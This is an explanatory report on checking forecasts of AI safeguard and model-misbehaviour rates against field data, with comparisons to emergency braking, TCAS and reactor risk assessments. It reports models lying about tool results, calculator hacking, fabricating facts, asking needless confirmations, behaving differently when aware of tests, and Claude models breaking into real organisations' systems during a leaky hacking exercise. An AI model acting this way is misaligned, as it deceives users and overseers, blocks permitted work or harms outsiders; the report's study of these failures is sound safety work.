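Someone also has to know which actions are harmful. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this requirement by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and nobody has to look up the answer. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also needs statements with exact opposites, which shell commands don't have.

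Very good safeguards are the hardest to test for dependence. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If two checks each miss one harmful action in 10,000 and fail independently, both will miss the same action one time in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 300 million planted actions without a joint miss. A designer who can't run that test can still claim a joint miss rate of at most one in 10,000, because the upper Fréchet bound holds however closely the checks' failures coincide.

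## Have predictions for AI systems matched what happened after release?

Scheerer's plausibility checks could show that a prediction made sense, but confirming that it was right requires field data, the records of what a system did in real use. In 2026, OpenAI published a large comparison of forecasts with field data on how often a model misbehaves, which is easier to check than how much a safeguard helps.

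### What a fair check requires

Analysts have to commit to a forecast before they look at the outcomes. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the model until it fits the outcomes, perhaps without meaning to. Researchers often guard against this by registering the forecast in a public archive, together with the test they will apply to it.

Checking a forecast also requires measuring the same thing before and after release. AI companies often count misbehaviour with a grader, a language model that checks whether each response breaks a given rule. If a company switches to a stricter grader after release, an accurate forecast will look too low.

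Checking a forecast of rare failures takes a lot of data. In the running example, the forecast is 69 harmful actions per million tasks, so the first 10,000 tasks will probably contain one or none. That result would also fit a forecast three times as high.

Even a count of exactly 69 in a million tasks would confirm only the rate *with* the checks. The risk ratio also depends on how many harmful actions would have taken effect without them, which the records don't show because the checks were on. Comparing the months before and after a safeguard's introduction is a poor way to estimate this number, because other things change too. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that they typically varied more during one model's time in service than they changed from one model to the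 next. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but such updates would also distort a before-and-after comparison.

### Finding out what would have happened without the safeguard

In a staged rollout, a company turns the safeguard on for some users first and compares them with the rest. It has to choose those users at random, which Anthropic did not do in its comparison of flagged sessions.

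A company can also keep a small random share of traffic without the safeguard after everyone else has it. This is called held-out traffic. The smaller the share, the fewer people go unprotected, but the less precise the comparison. For a million tasks in the running example, the trade-off is roughly this:

| Tasks without the checks | Expected harmful actions | Where the measured risk ratio would usually fall |
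|---|---|---|
| Half | 535 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 1 percent | 78 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| None | 69 | No measurement possible |

Splitting the tasks evenly results in more than 450 extra harmful actions, which few companies could justify if each action might destroy someone's work. Also, if attackers can find the unprotected accounts, they will move there, and the safeguard will appear to prevent attacks that it only diverted.

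The third method is to run the safeguard silently. It checks every action and records which ones it would have blocked, but lets them all proceed, so the company can also see what those actions led to. Anthropic did something similar in September 2026, when it ran existing safeguards over recordings of sessions that had gone wrong. Silent running also measures false alarms without blocking legitimate work. But someone still has to work out which actions were harmful, including the ones the safeguard didn't flag. Silent running also misses retries, because agents are never blocked. If half of blocked agents retry, a silent test in the running example would give a risk ratio of 0.069, when the true figure with the checks switched on is 0.129.

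### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues set out to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past real conversations with the new model:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, each with the conversation that led up to it.
2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it.
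3. Have the new model write the reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Use a grader to count the replies that show each tracked kind. The share of such replies is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare.

Scheerer had to assume how often a car's camera images would be blurred or dark. Deployment simulation doesn't have to assume how common each kind of conversation is, because a random sample contains each kind about as often as users start it.

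The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. It left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate speech, and most of the others concern deception, such as lying about what a tool returned.

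The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved simulation, and they first looked at the outcomes the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcomes, but too late for OpenAI to use them in deciding whether to release the model.

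After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. Correcting them made deployment simulation look worse, and the paper gives the results for the original, revised and corrected versions.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest prediction for each category is whether the new model will misbehave more or less than the old one. OpenAI's existing method, Challenging Prompts, tests each model on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this method with deployment simulation on disallowed content, using the cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

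There are only 13 cases, but in five of them the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong, and the reverse never happened. Challenging Prompts made six errors, three of them on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts.

The comparison also leaves out small changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be small. The results for all 27 cases are therefore a better guide to the accuracy a company can expect from a forecast. The simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

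Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the errors for GPT-5.4 were much larger:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
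| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something, tripled after release. The forecast was that it would almost disappear, which was too low by a factor of 21. Lying about tools also tripled, and the forecast for that was nearly exact.

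Deployment simulation had a median error of 1.5 across the 20 categories, about the same as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where rates changed more: it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

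Williams and colleagues had registered a formal test of this comparison. If K of N real replies show a behaviour and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better because they mean the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. Averaged over the categories, deployment simulation scored slightly worse than the assumption of no change, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation scored much better on lying about tools but worse by about the same amount on fabricated facts, and its error on calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Deployment simulation did better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories.

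The evidence that deployment simulation is better than doing nothing comes from the large changes, which are the ones a company most needs to know about. But the method is occasionally off by a factor of 21, so a reassuring forecast is weak evidence on its own.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations in the simulation and had GPT-5.4 generate new replies. Any gap between the new replies and the originals had to come from the simulation. That gap was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

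They suspect that the main fault was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since fixed it. This is encouraging, but the explanation came after the forecast had missed, and the fix still needs to be tested with a new forecast.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, explains that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much for new measurements to be comparable with the old forecasts. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. This figure excludes any change in how people use a new model, so it measures how realistic the simulation is rather than how accurate the forecasts were.

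OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, because errors common to both simulations cancel, as they do in a ranking of two designs. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

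The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had few tests so far, because few new kinds have appeared. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only significant one that Williams and colleagues know of in these releases. They established after release that their automated search would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would occur in more than about 0.003 percent of replies, and their search of 700,000 real conversations found none. This result depends on the assumption that the search catches every new behaviour that appears at least ten times.

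### Does the model know that it is being tested?

Another weakness of traditional tests is that a model may recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 recordings of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones as tests. For every group of traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9 percent, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

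They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for good behaviour. These appeared in 0.018 percent of real conversations, 0.007 percent of replayed ones and 27 percent of tests designed to reveal scheming. On this evidence, replayed chats are much closer to real use than traditional tests are. The search depends on the model writing down its suspicions, which future models may not do.

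### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a recorded chat requires little beyond its text, but a coding agent's next step may depend on files, web pages and services that have changed since the recording. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would solve this, but the agent could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model make up the results that the tools would have returned. They tried this on about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using its coding agent, Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw a real and a simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first the simulated version fooled it only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator:

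- the recording of the original session;
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time;
- a database of past tool results;
- read-only access to network services.

With all of these, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if it could not tell them apart. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks this way, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

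A simulator can produce recordings that fool a judge and still predict the wrong rate of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehaviour, so a simulator whose tools fail slightly less often than real ones could underestimate the rate, even if its recordings are convincing.

Later results for agents are less reassuring about evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original recordings. The recordings came from several models, so part of the difference between them and Astra's replays may arise because Astra shows these signs more readily. The judge mistook the simulated continuations for real ones 42.6 percent of the time,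 which OpenAI considers the more informative figure.

In this replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness of being tested, Astra still did better by about the same margin. The ranking therefore seems fairly reliable, although this check can only detect awareness that appears in the models' written reasoning. The absolute rate of 0.063 percent is harder to trust, because a model that suspects a test may behave unusually well.

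### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting the collectors publish the transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, and compared the results with real-world rates of misalignment in 19 categories.

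The average error was roughly a factor of three for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Across all five models, 95 percent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The estimated and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, but the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude, so a method could achieve a fair correlation just by distinguishing common behaviours from rare ones. Choosing the better of two models is a harder test, and Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat identified the better model 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

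This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years out of date. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six categories involving agents and tools, such as misreporting completed work, which short chats rarely elicit. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 1.75 using recent private conversations and 2.44 using WildChat.

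Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made estimates of concealed uncertainty much worse.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts. They had no field data from companies other than OpenAI, so nobody yet knows whether the method is as accurate for those companies' models.

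### A model's behaviour and a safeguard's benefit

These studies validate forecasts of how a model behaves in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but not forecasts of what a safeguard adds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that its forecasts cover the model alone, without the other layers that OpenAI uses to stop disallowed replies, and that OpenAI expects the rates in actual use to be lower. The designer of those layers would want to know how much lower.

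Deployment simulation could be extended to predict the effect of a safeguard such as an output filter. A designer could replay the same conversations with and without the filter and compare the rates of harmful replies, which would give a risk ratio before release. The designer could then check that ratio against held-out traffic. But the replay stops after one reply, so it would miss anything a user does after being refused. People who mean harm would probably rephrase the request, so the forecast would overstate the filter's benefit.

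The forecasts also depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on them when a model gains new abilities or tools. Past conversations contain no requests for things the old model couldn't do, so replaying more of them won't show how the new model handles such requests.

### The test network that was not isolated

Even a good forecast of a model's behaviour is of little use if the analyst is wrong about where the model will act. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the model, Claude, was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the internet connection was open. Neither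 Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew this.

Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in its first search.

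The isolated network was a safeguard, and everyone involved treated its miss probability as zero. Every path in an event tree for these exercises would have ended inside a fictional network, with no harm to outsiders whatever the model did. Neither sensitivity analysis nor interval analysis could have corrected this error, because the tree would have had no parameter for an open connection.

Anthropic also went without other protections because of the same mistaken belief. It runs these exercises without its released models' safeguards against hacking, to measure what the underlying model can do, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the exercise is properly contained. An analyst who treated the network and those safeguards as independent layers would have missed that Anthropic switched off the safeguards because it was relying on the network for containment.

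A long record of harmless runs would also have been weak evidence, because all runs in the same setting share its network connection. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of settings, not the number of runs. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found six that had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents happened in exercises from the same supplier. Anthropic believes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the fault sooner. An easy first step would be to try to reach an outside address from inside each new setting.

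Anthropic's tests before release had also not shown how the models would behave once they were online. The company says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It has since built simulated exercises of this kind, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. As with fault injection, these figures measure how often a model acts harmfully once testers have created the situation. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use, so it can't forecast harm from these figures.

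Anthropic also replayed key moments from the incidents with newer models. It cautions that these replays may not be reliable, because the newer model takes a single step after a long series of actions by another model. Deployment simulation for coding agents has the same limitation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but the runs behind Anthropic's incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, long enough for a model's early mistakes to affect its later actions.

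## How have such predictions fared for cars, aircraft and power plants?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) does for a driver roughly what a checker does for a coding agent. It monitors the road ahead with sensors and brakes the car if a collision looks imminent. Engineers predicted its benefit when few cars had it. Manufacturers have since sold millions of cars with AEB and millions without it, so researchers can compare the predictions with crash records.

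### Replaying recorded crashes

Many of the forecasts came from replaying real crashes on a computer:

1. Engineers reconstruct how the vehicles moved in the last seconds before a crash.
2. They add a model of the safeguard, including its sensors, its delay and its braking force.
3. They add a rule for what the driver does.
4. They run the scene again and check whether the vehicles still collide.

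If 60 percent of the crashes no longer happen, the risk ratio is 0.4. As in the two-check example, this ratio doesn't depend on how often drivers get into dangerous situations. But the sample contains only crashes that happened without the safeguard, so it can't include crashes that AEB causes, for example by braking hard for a shadow.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reviewed both simulations and studies of real crash records in *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) prevented 40 to 72 percent of the crashes it was meant to prevent in the simulations, but 27 to 46 percent in the studies of real crashes. Tan and colleagues explain that the simulations describe ideal conditions, while the real benefit depends on how often people use the system, how they drive and what the roads are like.

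Newer cars have closed much of the gap between predicted and measured effects. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* combined carmakers' equipment lists with police reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Both figures are within the range the simulations predicted. It seems that some simulations described a better system than those on sale at the time, and that carmakers later caught up.

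Other forecasts were much too low. Kusano and Gabler (2012), in *Safety Benefits of Forward Collision Warning, Brake Assist, and Autonomous Braking Systems*, replayed 1,396 rear-end crashes from a US national sample. They predicted that an early system would prevent only 3.2 to 7.7 percent of such crashes, depending on how many of its functions a car had. *Effectiveness of low speed autonomous emergency braking in real-world rear-end crashes* (2015) found a 38 percent reduction in data from several countries, so even the highest forecast was only about a fifth of the observed reduction. The error is smaller when measured as a risk ratio, which was predicted to be 0.92 and observed to be 0.62.

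The modelled system mostly made crashes milder. Kusano and Gabler expected it to reduce the number of belted drivers with moderate to fatal injuries by 29 to 50 percent. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, so a crash that became less severe in the simulation may be missing from the real statistics. Differences between the modelled system and the ones that manufacturers sold probably matter too. But Kusano and Gabler correctly predicted that a warning alone would help least and that automatic braking would add to the benefit, judging by the later evidence that Tan and colleagues reviewed.

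Field results also have errors. Drivers who pay extra for automatic emergency braking (AEB) may drive more carefully, or drive less. One remedy, called induced exposure, is to use crashes that the safeguard can't affect as a baseline. Suppose cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hits them from behind, while similar cars with AEB do so 62 times. The reduction is then 38 percent, and differences in mileage largely cancel. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used this method alongside a direct comparison of crash rates per insured vehicle.

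Induced exposure can't separate the effects of two safeguards that manufacturers sell together. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* warns that most of the cars in its study also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front and may account for some of the benefit. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a US research group funded by insurers.) The PARTS data, in contrast, understate the effect of AEB when it is on, because they record whether a car left the factory with AEB, not whether the driver had it switched on. If AEB prevented 60 percent of crashes when on, and was on in 85 percent of the relevant situations, the records would show a reduction of 51 percent.

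A field result for one kind of crash is also a poor predictor of the result for another. PARTS found that automatic emergency braking designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 percent.

### The assumed driver

Step 3 of the replay, the rule for how the driver reacts, can change a forecast as much as the safeguard's design. In one simulation that Tan and colleagues describe, the car was the same in every run, but AEB prevented 64 percent of crashes if the driver didn't react to the warning or the automatic braking, 72 percent if the driver braked lightly, and 85 percent if the driver braked as hard as possible.

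*Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) directly tested how the choice of driver model affects forecasts, using 34 rear-end crashes from SHRP2, a US study that recorded people during their everyday driving. Different kinds of driver model gave very different forecasts for a system that only warns the driver, but the choice hardly mattered for AEB. This result need not conflict with the range of 64 to 85 percent, because the two studies changed different things. The wide range comes from how hard the driver brakes on top of the automatic braking, and the driver can add little if the car will brake fully on its own.

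Having a person approve an agent's commands is like the warning system, because both depend on a person reacting. A forecast of how well human approval works would therefore depend heavily on how quickly the simulated approver tires.

### Driverless cars

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in five US metropolitan areas. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of Waymo's software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, which are too rare to study any other way. The paper cites estimates that establishing how well such a system prevents deaths would take more than ten billion miles of driving.

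Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They then replaced the human drivers with the software, one at a time. An initiator is the road user whose unexpected move started the crash, and a responder is the one who had to react.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash milder | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
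| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided the crash in 84 of the 91 simulations, or 92 percent. In the three simulations with no change, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

By the end of June 2026, the real cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024.

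The 92 and 95 percent figures are close partly by luck. The simulations covered only fatal crashes in one suburb, modeled a single outcome for each, and left out crashes that only a driverless car would have. Scanlon and colleagues warned against treating the results as a full estimate of the safety benefit. In the Phoenix area, where the simulated crashes took place, Waymo's figures imply one serious crash where nine or ten were expected. With so few events, the true reduction there could be from about 40 to nearly 100 percent.

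The simulation is more convincing as a forecast of *where* the software would help least:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected for human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. A car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. The category also includes any crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead, so it doesn't exactly match the three simulations.

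The human comparison figures are also estimates. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

IIHS's independent study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives some support for the result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. Crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them were 68 percent less frequent overall. That reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles and the rate was 4 percent higher than for human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to judge which reports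 to count, and kept only 22 percent of the 736 public-road crashes that involved automated driving at various companies. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies did not publish their driverless mileage.

These results may not apply elsewhere. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's human comparison figures exclude freeways.

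### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have it, the units coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. Collisions between airliners are so rare that crash records can't show what share of them TCAS prevents, so designers rely on simulation instead.

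Analysts use radar recordings to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another. It gives the probabilities of different heights, speeds, turns and climb rates. A simulation draws many encounters from the model and runs each one twice, with and without TCAS. The risk ratio is the number of near-collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it.

The simulation also needs a model of how pilots respond. The standard simulated pilot starts to respond five seconds after the instruction and then climbs or descends at a set rate. The results depend heavily on this assumption. International design standards require a risk ratio of at most 0.04 when both crews follow their instructions, but allow 0.32 when the other aircraft has TCAS and its crew does not respond. If that happened in a fifth of encounters, the overall ratio at those limits would be 0.8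 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.10, more than double the 0.04 limit for crews who all respond.

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, but they continued to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS instruction, which was also to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

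If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both the controller and TCAS and flown level, the Boeing would probably have passed beneath them. A model in which pilots either follow TCAS or do nothing can't produce this accident. The controller and TCAS were both safeguards against collision, but together they did worse than TCAS alone would have. Multiplying miss probabilities can't represent that, even with a correction for dependent failures, because it assumes that adding a second safeguard never increases the risk.

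One accident can't show whether 0.04 was an accurate forecast for crews who obey TCAS, but this one did lead to two changes that address the risk of crews not obeying. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's, and a later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

### Nuclear reactors

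Probabilistic risk assessments of reactors often report a core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year in which the fuel is badly damaged. In 1975, WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years. In 2016, the NRC collected more recent calculations for 61 US reactors. They ranged from 0.04 to 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a median of about 0.5.

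The rate in the historical record is higher, but how much higher depends on what one counts. The NRC lists several estimates that outside analysts made after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and adds one of its own for the United States:

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad worldwide count | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| Worldwide, without doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
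| Chernobyl and three Fukushima reactors | 4 | 14,500 | 2.8 |
| Fukushima only, among reactors with similar containment | 3 | 1,900 | 15.8 |
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |

For the United States alone, the gap may be due to chance. At a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 17 percent chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. The NRC's 90 percent range for the US record runs from about 0.1 to 8 per 10,000 reactor-years, so the median calculation could be anywhere from five times too high to sixteen times too low.

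The worldwide record is harder to explain as chance. If every reactor in the world had been as safe as the median US calculation, the probability of six or more accidents in 15,400 reactor-years would be about 0.015 percent. Three of the six happened at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled several reactors. Counting Fukushima once leaves four accidents, and the probability rises only to 0.8 percent. This shows that the world's reactors as a group have not been as safe as that median, but not that the calculations for US reactors are wrong, because they were never meant to describe a reactor like Chernobyl's.

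The NRC objects that such pooling treats reactors in different countries and decades as interchangeable. Calculated frequencies for different US plants vary by more than a factor of ten, and operators have made many improvements in response to past accidents and to the risk assessments themselves. On this view, an accident in 1979 is weak evidence of the risk at a plant that has since changed its equipment and procedures.

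Rose and Sweeting tested the claim that safety has improved. They analysed past core-melt accidents, estimated one per 3,704 reactor-years, and found little or no sign of learning, depending on which accidents they counted. But with so few accidents, even a substantial improvement would be hard to detect. The NRC has good reasons not to use a world average for a particular plant, but critics can fairly ask why the calculated rates are so often below the observed ones. The NRC accepts that analysts should examine their usual assumptions when the difference is large.

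WASH-1400's numbers were disputed, but it was right about some causes of accidents. It identified small leaks and operator errors as important contributors to risk, and both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

When a plant alters its equipment, the NRC trusts the predicted change in core-damage frequency more than the predicted frequency itself, for the same reason that a model can rank two similar designs more reliably than it can predict either one's failure rate. Predictions of change are the strongest kind in theory, but they are also the hardest to check. The NRC treats a change of 0.01 per 10,000 reactor-years as small. That is one accident per million reactor-years, and a hundred reactors would need 10,000 years to accumulate that much experience.

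### What AI safeguards lack

In the two car cases, forecasts of which safeguard would work better, or where one would help least, did well. The better forecasts of how many crashes would remain with AEB were within about a factor of two. There is too little data on reactors to confirm even the order of magnitude of the forecasts for them. Predictions of exact rates have done poorly across engineering, including the handbook predictions for electronic parts and the estimates that assumed independence in Knight and Leveson's software experiment.

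Forecasts for AI safeguards are likely to have larger errors, partly because AI components change faster. A car keeps much the same brakes for its whole life, and researchers had years to collect crashes involving each generation of AEB. An AI company may replace both the agent and its checker before it has recorded enough harmful actions to test a forecast. Attackers also adapt to a checker, a problem that AEB does not face.

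Outsiders can also count car crashes more easily than an AI agent's mistakes. A crash that sets off an airbag usually leaves a police report or an insurance claim. If an agent deletes a file, only its user may know, and the user may not notice for weeks. Records for driverless cars are better, but IIHS still had to clean them extensively and lacked the mileage figures needed to calculate crash rates for most companies. A count of harmful agent actions is similarly hard to interpret without the number of tasks.

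AI companies could still borrow the car researchers' methods. Induced exposure, for example, needs only a type of failure that the safeguard does not affect. A company could count destructive commands per 10,000 ordinary programming errors, both for customers who use a checker and for those who don't. If the rate were 20 with the checker and 100 without it, the estimated risk ratio would be 0.2, even if one group gave its agents far more work. The estimate would be wrong if the checker also changed how often agents make programming errors, or if its users chose riskier tasks, so it would be weaker evidence than a randomised rollout. But the company would not have to withhold the checker from anyone who had asked for it.

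## How can a design-time prediction support a safety case?

A company that wants to release a coding agent can't wait for the field data that car researchers collect over years. It has to argue from what it knows before release, and it can do this with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

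*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot read files outside the project folder". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim. Many engineers also list defeaters, which are specific doubts that would overturn the argument if justified. Listing them lets reviewers investigate each doubt and makes it harder for a developer to collect only favourable evidence.

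An architecture model belongs mainly in the safety case's argument, because it is a rule for deriving a claim about the whole system from claims about its parts. The risk ratio of 0.069 for the two checks, for example, follows entirely from the coverage, the miss probabilities and the formula, so calculating it adds no new observation of the agent. Simulations can also supply evidence for one of the smaller claims. Lee and colleagues count such model-based evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as tests, expert judgement and field data.

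### A fivefold reduction, written as an argument

Suppose the designer of the two-check system claims that the checks reduce harmful actions at least fivefold, so that the risk ratio is at most 0.2. The claim needs support from five smaller ones:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: at least 93% of harmful actions reach the checks | Tests of every route by which the agent can act; records of earlier agents | The new agent uses other routes, or users switch the checks off |
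| Misses: check 1 misses at most 12% of the harmful actions it examines | A test with planted harmful actions | Real harmful actions are harder to recognise |
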